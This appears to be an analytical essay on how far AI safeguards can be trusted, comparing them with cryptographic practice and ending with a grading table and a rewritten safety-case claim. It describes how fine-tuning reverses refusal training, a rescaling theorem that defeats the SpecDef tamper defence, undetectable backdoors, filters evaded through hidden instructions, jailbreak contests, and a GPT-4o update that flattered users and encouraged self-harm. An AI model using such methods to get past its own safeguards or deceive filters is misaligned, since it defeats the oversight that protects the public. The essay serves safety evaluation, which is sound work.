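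Training resembles walking downhill in fog. The walker feels the slope underfoot and takes a step in the steepest direction. In a gently curved valley the steps can be long, but in a narrow, sharply curved one a long step lands high on the opposite side. Mathematicians measure the sharpest curvature by a number L, and the longest safe step is about 1/L. For the best method that uses only the slope, on a smooth, bowl-shaped problem, the number of steps k that guarantees an error within ε of the minimum satisfies

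k ≥ √(2Ld²/ε) − 1

where d is the distance from the starting point to the solution. Multiplying L by 10,000 therefore multiplies the number of steps by about 100. If L is large enough, each safe step becomes too small to have any useful effect.

Rosati and colleagues prove that a developer can raise the curvature as far as they like without changing the model's answers. Their method, SpecDef, makes some layers greatly amplify signals and adds layers that cancel the effect. Applying it to ten layers of a 20-billion-parameter model took less than 15 seconds. Ten earlier defences all failed once the researchers varied the attacker's step size. With SpecDef at a high enough setting, training broke down at every step size they tried. Three training methods that take account of curvature also failed to get around it.

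The formula gives a number of steps that is enough for an attacker, but it doesn't show that an attacker needs at least that many. Some bowl-shaped problems do take about that long, but a particular model may be easier, and a neural network's training problem is bowl-shaped only in places, if at all. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, which Rosati also led, notes that a certificate would need an upper limit on the attacker's progress. In some of the SpecDef tests, a low setting made training faster. SpecDef also blocks harmless training, so it has the same drawback as a definition that forbids everything.

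The paper's most important theorem shows how to undo such methods. Let M be the largest factor by which any layer stretches a signal. An attacker who understands the defence can reduce M to its k-th root by making the network at most about k times as large, again without changing its answers. If M is a billion and k is 3, M falls to 1,000. Once M is low enough, training works normally again.

This applies to any method that slows training by raising the curvature while leaving the model's behaviour unchanged. A companion theorem shows that a defender can raise curvature without limit only through the weights, provided that the inputs are bounded and the network's other components do not amplify signals much. Rosati and colleagues also reject two other defences, putting the dangerous solution far away and surrounding the model with traps where training gets stuck, but they base this on earlier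 research, not a theorem of their own. Their result therefore rules out a broad class of safeguards but not all of them. It does not settle how well data filtering works, since filtering changes what the model knows.

They also tested the theorem on a small language model with 360 million parameters. At a setting of 100,000, the attacker needed a model about four times as large as the protected one. When the defender raised the setting a hundredfold, to ten million, the attacker's model had to be about ten times as large as the protected one, and each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. Rosati and colleagues conclude that needing a larger model and more training time deters only attackers with little skill or money.

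### An extra digit for the defender

Suppose training works again once the stretching factor is down to 100. The attacker then needs M^(1/k) = 100, so

k = log M / log 100

A setting of 10^6 gives k = 3, and 10^12 gives k = 6. The defender has to square the setting to double the size of the attacker's model. Each extra digit in the setting makes the attacker's model larger by only half the size of the original network, whereas each extra digit in a secret key makes a search through all the keys ten times as long.

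| What the defender changes | Extra cost to the defender | Effect on the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Adds one bit to a 128-bit key | Less than 1% more key | Twice as many keys to try |
| Simulates attacks twice as long, as TAR could | About twice as much simulated training | Unknown until tested; one longer run can cancel the gain |
| Multiplies SpecDef's setting by ten | Almost none | A fixed addition to the size of the model |

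In the test on the small model, the resources the attacker needed grew somewhat faster than this formula predicts, because moderate stretching in many layers adds up, but the growth was far from exponential. The defender also can't keep adding digits, because the usual number formats stop at about 10^38. Even at that limit, with the same tolerance of 100, the attack would require a network only 19 times as large.

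The starting cost matters too. Casper and colleagues estimate that an attack costs tens of dollars, so a safeguard that makes it ten times as expensive raises the price only to hundreds. In cryptography, by contrast, going from AES-128 to AES-256 adds about 40% more work for the user (14 rounds instead of ten) and multiplies the number of possible keys by 2^128. A cryptanalyst may find a shortcut, as happened with HAWK, but even after that attack, the work needed to break HAWK grew exponentially with the size of the key.

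### Guarantees that do exist

Researchers can already prove some things about neural networks without any hardness assumption. One is certified robustness, a guarantee that no change to an input within a set distance will alter a classifier's answer. In a method that Jeremy Cohen and two colleagues analysed in 2019, the classifier looks at many copies of an image with random noise added and gives the most common answer. If at least a share p of all noisy copies would get that answer, nobody can change it by moving the image less than

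R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution. With p = 99%, R is about 2.3σ.

On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the method could guarantee a correct answer for 49% of images against any change of size 0.5, on a scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 1. An image of the usual size has about 150,000 such values, so an attacker who spreads the change evenly can move each one by only about 0.13% of its range. The guarantee does not cover an attacker who puts a large sticker on the object. It would be even harder to apply to jailbreaks, because two requests can mean the same thing without sharing a word. It also does not cover an attacker who changes the model's weights.

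Certified removal limits how much a model can differ, after a training example is removed, from one trained without that example. Under the definition Chuan Guo and colleagues proposed in 2019, the probability that the resulting model belongs to any given set of models can differ between the two procedures by a factor of at most e^ε. With ε = 0.1, the factor is about 1.1, so an observer could learn almost nothing about whether the model had ever been trained on the example. Guo and colleagues achieved this for linear models, which are much simpler than language models.

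This suits a person who wants their medical record removed, but a dangerous ability usually comes from many documents. If a developer removes a hundred examples one after another, the guaranteed factor can grow to e^10, or about 22,000, which is too large to be useful. Even perfect removal of every relevant document would only produce the model that data filtering would have produced, so it would resist retraining no better.

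*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* uses a model with a single weight, a, to show how little training might be needed to reverse a safeguard. The input X is either 1 or −1, the correct answer is X, and the model answers aX. If the developer releases the model with a = 0, it always answers 0, so its output contains no information about the correct answer. Yet one training step can change a to 1, after which the model is always right.

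The paper also reports a test on the real *Deep Ignorance* models. The researchers rewrote the filtered model's weights in a form that gave the same answers. A short attack then taught it the training questions as well as it taught the unfiltered model (69.3% correct versus 68.9%), but the filtered model still did worse on new questions (54% versus 60%). The paper's introduction calls the original tamper resistance an artefact of how the weights were expressed, which seems too strong given the remaining gap and only three runs per model. The test does show that a certificate has to hold for every way of rewriting the weights that takes little compute.

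Cryptography can also guarantee limits on how a model's weights have changed. *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (2026) defines a proof that a fine-tuned model differs from the original only in permitted ways, for example in a limited number of weights. Both parties first publish sealed records of their weights, called commitments, which they cannot later alter. An attacker with realistic computing power then has only a negligible chance of producing an acceptable proof for a forbidden change. A hospital could use this to check a model that a supplier had customised. The definition works because it doesn't refer to harm, and because the supplier needs the hospital to accept the proof. Someone who retrains a downloaded model for private use doesn't need anyone to accept a proof.

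### Hardness assumptions that work against the defender

So far, hardness assumptions have been more useful in AI for proving what defenders cannot do. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that hires an outside company to train a loan-approval model, and the company plants a backdoor in it. This hidden mechanism lets anyone with a secret key get a loan approved by making tiny changes to an application. The bank can test the model on as many past applications as it likes.

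If secure digital signatures exist, the company can add such a backdoor to any classifier, and nobody without the key can feasibly find an input on which the altered model and the original differ. This assumes that the bank can only query the model. For two simple kinds of neural network, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the backdoor can stay hidden even from someone who inspects all the weights and training data. One proof assumes that certain lattice problems are hard, and the other that it is hard to find a hidden cluster in a random graph.

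These are genuine reductions, since anyone who could detect the backdoor could also solve the underlying problem. They are possible because the company has a secret key and "the two models look the same" has an exact definition. The defender of an open-weight model has neither a secret key nor such a definition.

The theorem also limits certified robustness. Suppose a training method produced a classifier that nobody could fool with small changes to its input. If a backdoor of this kind exists for that method, there is also a classifier that whoever holds the backdoor's key can fool on every input, and no efficient test of the finished model could distinguish the two. This is mainly a problem for outside auditors, because a developer who trained the model and trusts its own staff and equipment can rely on other evidence.

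An undetectable backdoor may still be removable. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes ways to remove backdoors without finding them. The proofs depend on assumptions about the pattern the model was supposed to learn. Adding noise to inputs can also help, but only if the defender knows roughly how large the backdoor's changes are. A malicious trainer who knows what noise to expect can plan for larger changes.

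Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) use similar methods to study filters in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. Their main theorem assumes the existence of time-lock puzzles, which are messages that anyone can seal quickly but nobody can open without a set amount of computing time. They prove that if such puzzles exist, some language models cannot be protected by any filter that runs much faster than the model. An attacker can hide harmful instructions in prompts that look innocent to the filter, while the model has enough time to uncover them.

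They also prove versions in which the model itself cooperates with the attacker, using either a shared secret or a public key. These attacks defeat even slow filters, and the proofs need only the standard assumptions behind ordinary or public-key encryption.

The main theorem is that such models exist, though Ball and colleagues admit that the one they construct may behave in a contrived way. They reply that contrived weaknesses have caused real losses before, such as the theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum contracts in 2016. The result is a good reason to distrust a filter around a model of unknown origin. It is weaker evidence against a filter used by a company that trained its own model and can give the filter as much computing power as the model, or let it read the model's internal signals. The theorem does refute the claim that an external filter can make any model safe while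 using much less computing power than the model.

Ball and colleagues' theorem about filters on a model's *answers* is harder to apply. For any model, they construct another model and a standard of harm such that no efficient filter can distinguish the new model's harmful answers from the original's answers. Villa and colleagues object that the new model and the judge of harm in effect share a hidden channel, which is an odd idea of harm. Ball and colleagues use a standard that the filter cannot compute because a program that could easily recognise harm would already be the filter. This makes it awkward to prove a filter secure, since the proof is hardly needed if harm is easy to compute, and otherwise nobody can check automatically whether an attack succeeded.

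### What the proposed security games assume

Villa and colleagues nevertheless try to define such a game. A developer trains a system, and the rules specify what the attacker can do, such as read the weights, insert text that the system will read, or corrupt some of the training data. The attacker then chooses a request and wins if φ judges the result unacceptable. With p as the guaranteed chance of an acceptable result when nobody interferes, the attacker's advantage is

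Adv = Pr[attacker wins] − (1 − p)

Suppose a system fails 2% of the time, and an attacker can make it fail 30% of the time. The attacker's advantage is 0.30 − 0.02 = 0.28.

The game makes it easier to compare systems, because two developers can say which powers they gave the attacker. Its treatment of open weights is less helpful. An attacker who sees the weights still has to win against the developer's running system. The rules may also let an attacker supply training data, but training follows the developer's procedure. Trivial wins don't count, and Villa and colleagues give the example of training a model to say that elephants can fly and then asking it whether they can. Someone who downloads a model and retrains it to answer dangerous questions is doing much the same thing, and this is the main threat to an open-weight safeguard.

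Villa and colleagues also prove that if one AI system proposes useful answers and another rejects harmful ones, the combination is secure as long as both parts are. The proof has the form of a reduction, but it reduces the security of one AI system to the security of two others. Naor's Bob would ask whether the security of those two systems is any easier to believe than the security of the combination.

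Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Governable AI*, claim much more: provable safety against an AI with unlimited intelligence and the worst possible intentions. Their AI controls a machine, such as a car, only through a separate device that checks each command against rules written by people. Digital signatures protect the rules and the checking software from tampering. The proof assumes that:

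- the AI and the machine run on physically separate devices;
- the AI cannot attack the hardware;
- people can write rules that keep the machine safe if the device enforces them;
- two different files never have the same hash.

The assumption about the rules is the main difficulty. It is reasonable for a rule like "do not turn sharply at high speed", but nobody knows how to write a comparable rule for answers about biology. The assumption about hashes is false as written, because collisions must exist. Wang and colleagues acknowledge a tiny chance of a collision, and could repair the proof by assuming that nobody can *find* one.

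Wang and colleagues also argue that an infinitely intelligent AI could break a cryptographic system only by trying every key. SIKE and HAWK are counterexamples, because attackers found a better method against each. Finding better attacks takes intelligence, so assumptions that limit only an adversary's computing power are a poor fit for one with unlimited intelligence. Two of the three signature schemes the paper names, Ed25519 and ECDSA, usually rely on elliptic curves of about 256 bits, the size that came under suspicion in December 2026. Because the paper names its schemes, an engineer can replace them.

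The main theorem in *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does not need a hardness assumption. In the paper's system, an AI agent must describe each action in a strict format, and a logic program blocks any action that would violate fixed safety rules. If the system starts in a safe state and every permitted action leads to another safe state, it can never reach an unsafe one. For example, a program that records the running total can stop an agent from splitting a large forbidden payment into several small ones.

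This follows only if the formal description matches what the action does, the agent cannot change the rules, and the monitor sees every action. Wu and colleagues concede that translating open-ended language into logic is still an unsolved problem. No attack succeeded in their tests, but they tested only a few controlled scenarios and describe the results as illustrations of the mechanism. "Safe" again means that the agent obeyed the rules.

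Wang's and Wu's teams both put the guarantee outside the model, with good reason. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) points out that traditional security proofs depend on a small set of components that always behave as specified. A language model that correctly refuses 99% of forbidden actions doesn't meet that standard, because an attacker can look for the other 1%. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who made a hundred attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The paper calls provable defences built on such a model "perhaps impossible" and recommends checking the model's decisions against reliable information from other sources.

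An external check works only while the developer or operator controls the machine, since anyone running an open-weight model can leave the check out. Rosati and colleagues suggest two possible ways around this. Hardware attestation lets a chip prove which software it is running, and functional encryption lets people compute one chosen function of encrypted data without learning anything else about it. Either might eventually let people run a model without being able to read or alter its weights, which would again give the developer a secret that an attacker lacks.

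## What difference does it make if a broken safeguard can be replaced?

Since nobody can prove that a safeguard is hard to reverse, developers should expect some of their safeguards to fail. How much harm a failure does depends on how long it lasts. Suppose that after each repair, attackers need A days to find a new universal jailbreak, which then works for D days until the developer notices it and fixes it. The safeguard is open for a share of the time equal to

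D / (A + D)

With A = 60 and D = 10, the safeguard is open about 14% of the time. If the developer makes jailbreaks twice as hard to find, that falls to about 8%. Fixing them twice as fast has the same effect, so faster repair can make up for some weakness in the safeguard. If nobody can repair the safeguard, it stays open for good after the first break. Protection then depends entirely on A, which designers have tended to overestimate.

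In the earlier example with invented numbers, a universal jailbreak raised the rate of successful attacks from one a century to one every five years. If the developer fixes the jailbreak within a month, the expected number of extra successful attacks is at most about 0.016. If the jailbreak keeps working for five years, the expected number is 0.95, about sixty times as many.

### How cryptographers plan for failure

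Cryptographers choose many schemes through open competitions, partly to find failures early. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) points out that Anthropic's attack on HAWK, published in July 2026, endangered no system in use because HAWK was still a candidate. HAWK's designers did lose years of work. A separate team using GPT-5.6 had also attacked the scheme by a different mathematical route.

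NIST sets retirement dates even for algorithms that survive a competition. It first *deprecates* an algorithm, so federal users may keep using it at their own risk, and later *disallows* it. Some of these dates follow from gradual trends. *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (Barker, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that NIST required RSA keys of at least 1,024 bits in 2000 and raised the minimum to 2,048 bits in 2013, because computers had become faster and factoring methods had improved. Since 2005 it had also projected a further increase for 2031.

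A sudden discovery can make such a schedule too slow. In October 2026, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) set out NIST's plan for replacing the public-key algorithms that a quantum computer could break. Under the plan, NIST would deprecate RSA and elliptic curves of every approved size after 2030, according to Ivezic's *NIST IR 8547 Final* (2026), and disallow them after 2035, according to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026). Five weeks later, after the December announcements, NIST promised a faster timetable.

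Setting a deadline for replacing a broken safeguard doesn't ensure that people meet it. NIST's first deadline for ending SHA-1 signatures was the end of 2010, but its deadline for ending all uses of SHA-1 is the end of 2030. Barker and colleagues explain that some protocols had to keep accepting SHA-1 so that newer systems could still communicate with older ones. Triple DES, a stopgap introduced in 1999, had a better replacement in AES by 2001, but NIST didn't disallow it until 2024. Hurst (2026) notes in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* that US agencies had until December 2009 to add protective signatures to their internet domain names, and that nearly seventeen years later some federal domains still lack them.

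Engineers can shorten these delays by making algorithms easy to swap, which cryptographers call crypto agility. When two computers connect, they can choose an algorithm from a list that both support, so an operator can retire one by deleting it from the list. If a device has its algorithm or key size built in, its owner may have to replace the whole device. Even when the software allows a swap, the new algorithm can put more load on networks. An ML-DSA signature takes up 2,420 bytes, compared with 384 for an RSA signature of similar strength against ordinary computers. Attackers can also exploit old algorithms left on the list. In 2015, researchers showed that an attacker could trick browsers and servers into using deliberately weak keys that dated from the export rules of the 1990s.

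Cryptographers can also pair two schemes that rest on different problems, as Google and Cloudflare did with SIKE. In the pairing that Chrome recommends, two computers agree on one secret with X25519, an elliptic-curve scheme, and another with ML-KEM, then combine them into a single key. This takes some extra computing, but if each scheme has an independent 10% chance of failing within ten years, the chance that both fail is 1%.

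A badly written rule for retiring an old algorithm could also forbid pairing it with a post-quantum scheme. In *NISTIR 8647, Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*, Bernstein (2024) asked NIST to retire elliptic curves much faster, but to say clearly that people could still pair them with post-quantum schemes. Ivezic reports that the final plan confirms a way to get paired key exchange approved.

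### The migration of December 2026

These arrangements faced an urgent test in December, after Anthropic and OpenAI had privately reported weaknesses in cryptography already in use. The NSA stressed in its advisory that being able to replace an algorithm matters as much as the algorithm's strength (Otto 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Eight large technology companies backed the government's advice in OpenAI's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography*, though it sets no deadlines. Browser makers and AI companies then began to set their own, the first in Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026). The earlier government and industry dates in the table come mainly from *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* (Coker 2026).

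| Who | Deadline | What has to happen | When they set it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA | 1 January 2027 | New purchases for national security systems use quantum-resistant algorithms | Before December 2026 |
| Google | 15 March 2027 | Chrome stops trusting certificate authorities' P-256 keys | 3 December 2026 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | First half of 2027 | Both companies finish moving their own systems, with critical ones earlier | 5 December 2026 |
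| Cloudflare, Google and Microsoft | 2029 | Each company finishes its own migration | Before December 2026 |
| US federal agencies | End of 2030 and end of 2031 | The most important systems change how they exchange keys, then how they sign | June 2026 |
| Britain's National Cyber Security Centre | 1 January 2031 | Organisations finish their most important migration work | 2025 |

Anthropic and OpenAI said they had planned to finish "several years out". They know what the weaknesses are, so their haste is some evidence that the weaknesses are serious. Britain's agency also received a briefing, but it kept its old date and still recommends a measured approach for most users.

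A safeguard can be replaced quickly when it is already renewed often, as website certificates are. From 15 March, Chrome will reject any website certificate that depends on an authority with a P-256 key. Hurst (2026), in *Why your CA is about to have a busy December*, found that this affects about 23% of the web's unexpired certificates. But certificates expire within months, so nearly all of these will have lapsed by the deadline, and most websites will get a suitable replacement at a routine renewal.

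The certificate authorities have more to do, and some are better prepared than others. Of the 64 elliptic-curve certificates from which the authority DigiCert issues others, 53 already use curves larger than P-256. Google Trust Services has nine such certificates, and all of them use P-256. Hurst, who founded it, says the choice made sense at the time because everyone was planning for quantum computers, which would break P-256 and P-384 alike, so the larger curve seemed to add overhead without protection. The larger curve is useful now because the new threat appears to come from ordinary computers. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has described a significant advance in using ordinary computers to attack at least one widely used public-key system.

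Moving fast has risks too. Soghoian fears that rushed changes could take down important systems in an upgrade as large as the one for Y2K, but without the years of planning and testing. He also points out that if the NSA already knew of the weaknesses and kept them secret, an earlier warning could have avoided the rush.

The replacement also needs a backup. If Valsorda is right that 256-bit curves are much weaker than people thought, the curve in the recommended pair may add little protection, and the traffic then depends on ML-KEM alone. After its November results on lattices, Anthropic said it was "somewhat less confident" over the long run in the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. NIST already has a signature standard based on hash functions, but the key-exchange backup that does not use lattices is still unfinished, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The Government Wants You to Hurry.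 The Backup Plan Isn't Built* (2026).

While this work goes on, Anthropic and OpenAI are restricting access to their findings and strengthening the safeguards that stop their models from helping people develop similar attacks. Even a safeguard that only delays attackers is useful here, because engineers are replacing the vulnerable systems in the meantime.

### Data recorded before the upgrade

Replacing an encryption algorithm protects only what people send afterwards. An eavesdropper can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it when a method becomes available. Hurst writes in his article on the NSA that even if both ends of a connection upgrade next year, whoever recorded today's traffic will still have their copy. The NSA says, in an announcement quoted by Tsai (2026) in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, that adversaries are already collecting data to decrypt later.

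The mathematician Michele Mosca expressed the problem as a simple inequality. Let x be the number of years the data must stay secret, y the years needed to replace the encryption, and z the years until someone can break it. Some data will be exposed too early if

x + y > z

Suppose a hospital's records must stay secret for 25 years and the hospital needs four years to upgrade its encryption. The last record sent under the old encryption goes out in year four and must stay secret until year 29. An attack at any time before then exposes some records too early, even if it comes decades after the upgrade.

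Signatures on websites and software updates are different because a forgery is useful only while somebody still accepts it. If everyone stops trusting an algorithm before attackers can forge its signatures, the attackers gain nothing. This helps explain why the US government gave its agencies an earlier deadline for key exchange than for signatures. An attack that runs on ordinary computers makes signatures more urgent, since it could let someone impersonate a website or sign a malicious update long before a large quantum computer exists. Chrome's first deadline is therefore for signatures. Hurst adds that even after browsers are given a new authority to trust, they remain exposed until they stop trusting the old one.

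### What the developer of a hosted model can do

The developer of a hosted model can change a filter, ban an account, restrict what the model will discuss, or withdraw the model, and users cannot refuse the change. The safety case described earlier, which AISI helped write for a hosted assistant, depends on this control.

Anthropic has published some of the most detailed tests of safeguards on a hosted model. In early 2025 it described filters called constitutional classifiers, which it trained using a written list of permitted and forbidden content. In the first test, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours trying to get a prototype to answer ten forbidden questions for a prize of up to $15,000. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

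Anthropic then built a more usable version. In an automated test with 10,000 jailbreak attempts, 4.4% succeeded, compared with 86% against the model without the filters. The new version raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points, though it added about 24% to the cost of running the model. Anthropic put it online for a week and invited the public to attack it. Of the 339 participants, four got through all eight levels of the challenge, at least one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid out $55,000.

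The first test alone would have supported a persuasive "we tried and failed" claim. A larger and more varied group then beat the usable version within a week. This is a fairly good result for a company that controls the model, because it can buy the jailbreak from its discoverer and retrain the filters. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that a later generation of the filters gave strong protection against universal jailbreaks in more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, while refusing only 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

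In the AISI comparison described earlier, experts needed about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for the first model and more than seven hours for the second, released six months later. This is a large improvement, but seven hours is short compared with most repair times. If such an expert started again after every repair and published each jailbreak, and repairs took ten days, the safeguard could be bypassed about 97% of the time. In practice, a hosted safeguard relies as much on other protections as on its own strength. Few people have that much skill, many of those who do report what they find, and the company can ban accounts that keep probing.

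Developers publish much less about how quickly they respond. When Anthropic announced stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it described how it would look for jailbreaks and retrain its filters on similar examples, but it did not commit to a repair time. The daily patches and one-month limit in Clymer and colleagues' safety case describe a hypothetical company. Outsiders therefore have some evidence about A but very little about D. D also includes the time before anyone notices the jailbreak. If a criminal uses a jailbreak secretly for nine days and the company then fixes it in one, halving the repair time reduces the exposure only from ten days to nine and a half.

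Repairing a safeguard also cannot take back answers the model has already given, because the attacker keeps a copy, as with recorded traffic. This matters little if a harmful project needs months of help, since a repair after two weeks interrupts it, but if one answer is enough, the safeguard has to work the first time.

### Weights that nobody can recall

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users excessively. Casper and colleagues note that the model also encouraged self-harm in outside evaluation. By OpenAI's account, the update was fully available on Friday 25 April. The company changed the model's instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday, and the rollback took about 24 hours. The fault came from OpenAI's training rather than an attack, but the company could withdraw a model with a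 broken safeguard in the same way.

OpenAI cannot replace a broken safeguard in copies of gpt-oss that people have already downloaded. When Casper and colleagues wrote their review, people were downloading the larger model more than three million times a month from a single website. That site could stop offering it, which would make the model harder to get, but nobody can reliably stop people from using or sharing the copies they have. OpenAI could also publish a version with better safeguards, and honest users might switch to it, but an attacker would keep the old one.

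The difficulty of replacing a broken safeguard on released weights is a bigger difference from cryptography than the lack of proofs. When a cipher fails, the people at risk can usually protect themselves whatever the attacker does. For example, a bank can change its encryption, and a browser can refuse an old certificate. A failed safeguard on released weights would have to be replaced on the attacker's own computer. The closest match in cryptography is recorded traffic, where the attacker also holds a copy that no upgrade can reach. But old secrets often lose their value with time, and an eavesdropper must have recorded the traffic when it was sent.

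A released model also becomes less important as others overtake it. If a more capable model without safeguards is already available, releasing another may add little danger, which is partly why OpenAI compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1. But the old model keeps its abilities, and better software or training data may make it more dangerous than it was at release.

Society can still respond in ways that do not depend on the attacker. AISI suggests strengthening likely targets, such as critical infrastructure, against what new models can do. People can patch vulnerable software or stockpile vaccines without recalling any copies of a model. As in cryptography, the people at risk can then make the repair themselves, but building such defences can take years.

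Permanence has advantages too. Researchers can repeat an experiment on the same open-weight model years later, and a business that depends on one doesn't have to worry that its supplier will withdraw it. These are good reasons to release weights, but they don't make a false claim about a safeguard any easier to correct.

### Releasing a model in stages

A developer can delay the irreversible step of publishing a model's weights. Casper and colleagues describe staged deployment, in which a developer first offers partial access, watches for unexpected uses, and can change the safeguards or the release plan before publishing.

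Withholding a model delays access to its capabilities only until someone else releases a similar one. In 2019, OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, from the smallest of four versions in February to the largest in November, and reported seeing no strong evidence of misuse in between. By November, two graduate students had already trained and published their own copy of the largest version.

Limited access can also fail. In February 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA models to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them online for anyone to download. A developer who keeps the model on its own servers during the early stages avoids this kind of leak, but learns mainly about jailbreaks. To find out how well the safeguards resist retraining, it has to offer fine-tuning or let trusted testers work with the weights on its own machines.

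Testing in stages cannot reveal attacks that nobody has invented yet. In the earlier example, there was a 6% chance that a safeguard was already breakable and a 10% chance each year of a new method that works within the budget. After five years, the chance that a workable attack exists is 1 − 0.94 × 0.9^5, or about 44%. Suppose the developer keeps the model hosted for the first year, and that testing during this year would reveal every workable attack. If no attack appears, the chance that one exists by the end of year five is 1 − 0.9^4, or about 34%, so the year of waiting removes less than a quarter of the risk.

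### If someone steals the weights

Repairing a hosted model works only if nobody else has the weights. A thief who copies them can do whatever someone with an open-weight model can. The developer may not know about the theft, and withdrawing the hosted version would not affect the stolen copy.

The threat is serious. In 2024, researchers at RAND, an American research institute, listed 38 ways to attack the systems that hold a model's weights, and judged that defending against the most capable states would take years of further work. Anthropic and OpenAI say they have tightened security around their most capable models since finding the cryptographic weaknesses.

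Hosted models can be stolen, but they are still in a different position from open-weight models. If the chance of theft were 2% a year, a figure invented for illustration, it would be about 10% over five years, whereas publishing the weights gives everyone a copy immediately. A developer can also lower the chance of theft with better security.

The effect of a theft also depends on who steals the weights. An intelligence agency would probably keep them to itself, so a novice without money would still face the hosted model's filters and bans. But the agency could afford to reverse any safeguard built into the weights. After such a theft, the hosted model's safety case can still hold against novices, but it fails against the state that has the copy. If the thief posts the weights online, the safety case fails against novices as well.

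## Which safeguard claims deserve confidence, and how should a safety case state them?

A safety case reviewer rarely has time to attack the safeguard but can still ask six questions, all drawn from failures in cryptography or AI.

1. What attack budget does the claim cover? "Factoring is hard" does not tell users how long a key to choose, so cryptographers moved to numbers. TAR's designers stated a limit in training steps, and a retest could then show that it was too high.
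2. Could somebody show that the claim is false? Anyone could check a solution to the SIKE challenge for which Microsoft offered $50,000. No such contest could settle whether a model's safeguards are "highly robust".
3. Have independent people who knew the whole design attacked it, and for how long? Secrecy hid the weaknesses of GEA-1 and TEA1 for more than twenty years, and outsiders broke most of the AI defences they retested.
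4. How large is the margin? Attacks on AES-128 stop at seven of its ten rounds, so users were still safe when an AI model found a faster seven-round attack. TAR had no margin, because it failed at a fifth of the claimed number of steps.
5. Would anyone notice a break? Flame's makers kept their method of forging MD5 certificates to themselves, and someone who retrains an open-weight model at home can do the same.
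6. Could the developer then replace the safeguard? Certificate authorities could stop issuing SHA-1 certificates, but nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded.

Good answers to the first three questions don't guarantee that a safeguard will hold. SIKE would have done well on them, and it was still broken. Elliptic curves had a better record than SIKE, but 256-bit curves are probably weaker than people thought. When a failure would be serious, a reviewer should therefore give extra weight to the last two questions, which are about what happens if the other answers are wrong.

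### Grades for five kinds of safeguard

The grades below show how much weight a safety case can put on each safeguard against an attacker with $30,000, the limit in Clymer and colleagues' example. An A means the case could depend mainly on the safeguard for years, as a bank depends on AES. A B means it could do so with monitoring and a backup. A safeguard with a C can support another argument but not replace it. One with a D may delay the attacker somewhat, but the developer shouldn't count on it, and one with an F deserves no weight against a deliberate attacker.

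The first four rows assume open weights. With open weights, all four safeguards do badly on the last two questions, so the table gives the reasons, which differ between safeguards.

| Safeguard | Grade | Main reason | What would change the grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | F | Outsiders have reversed it many times, at little cost | Probably nothing, because the model still has the knowledge and needs only to be willing to use it |
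| Unlearning | D | Models regained most of the "removed" knowledge after retraining | Up, if retraining on unrelated text restored nothing and relearning took as long as it does in a filtered model |
| Tamper-resistant training | D | The designers stated budgets, but outsiders succeeded with much less | Up, if outsiders who chose the length and settings of their own attacks confirmed the designers' figure |
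| Data filtering | C | It resisted more retraining than the others, but only in small models and with a small budget | Up, if a large model withstood retraining with a tenth of its original computing; down, if supplying documents restored most of the dangerous help |
| Layered safeguards on a hosted model | B against novices | Experts still find jailbreaks, but the developer can detect and fix them | Up, if developers published their detection and repair times; down, if a few answers are enough to cause harm or somebody steals the weights |

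Hosted safeguards get the B more because the developer can respond to jailbreaks than because the safeguards themselves are strong. A company that leaves known jailbreaks open for months should therefore get a D, even if its filters are the same.

The C for filtering averages over different subjects. It seems fair for detailed biology, where a model needs particular facts. A D would be more realistic for hacking, where attackers and defenders share much of their knowledge.

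### Rewriting a claim

Suppose a developer has filtered dangerous biology out of a model's training data. It runs the model on its own servers and sells fine-tuning to customers. Its draft safety case contains the sentence "No known attack restores this ability." That sentence would be true even if nobody had tried. A more useful version, with invented numbers, might look like this:

| Part | New wording |
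|---|---|
| Claim and budget | A customer who spends up to $30,000 and three months on our fine-tuning service cannot raise the model's score on our 400 secret biology questions above 50% while keeping at least 90% of its general ability. The model now scores 30%. A copy trained on unfiltered data scores 70%. |
| Test record | In autumn 2026, three outside teams who knew the full design each spent $100,000 and three months trying. The best score was 42%. The same teams found eight of ten flaws that we had planted in other copies. |
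| Expiry date | The claim lapses on 30 June 2027 unless new teams repeat the tests. |
| Events that reopen the case | Anyone passes 50% for less than $300,000; a new method restores filtered knowledge in a similar model; the price of fine-tuning halves; we update the model; or somebody copies the weights. We suspend fine-tuning while we investigate. |
| Second argument | If a customer restores the knowledge, a separate filter still checks every answer. Outside experts who attacked the unfiltered copy behind this filter needed at least 40 hours to get a useful set of answers, and we investigate suspicious accounts within a day. |

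The developer still has to justify the 50% threshold with separate evidence, such as a trial with novices, that a model scoring 50% gives little real help. Without that evidence, the claim could be true even if the model is dangerous.

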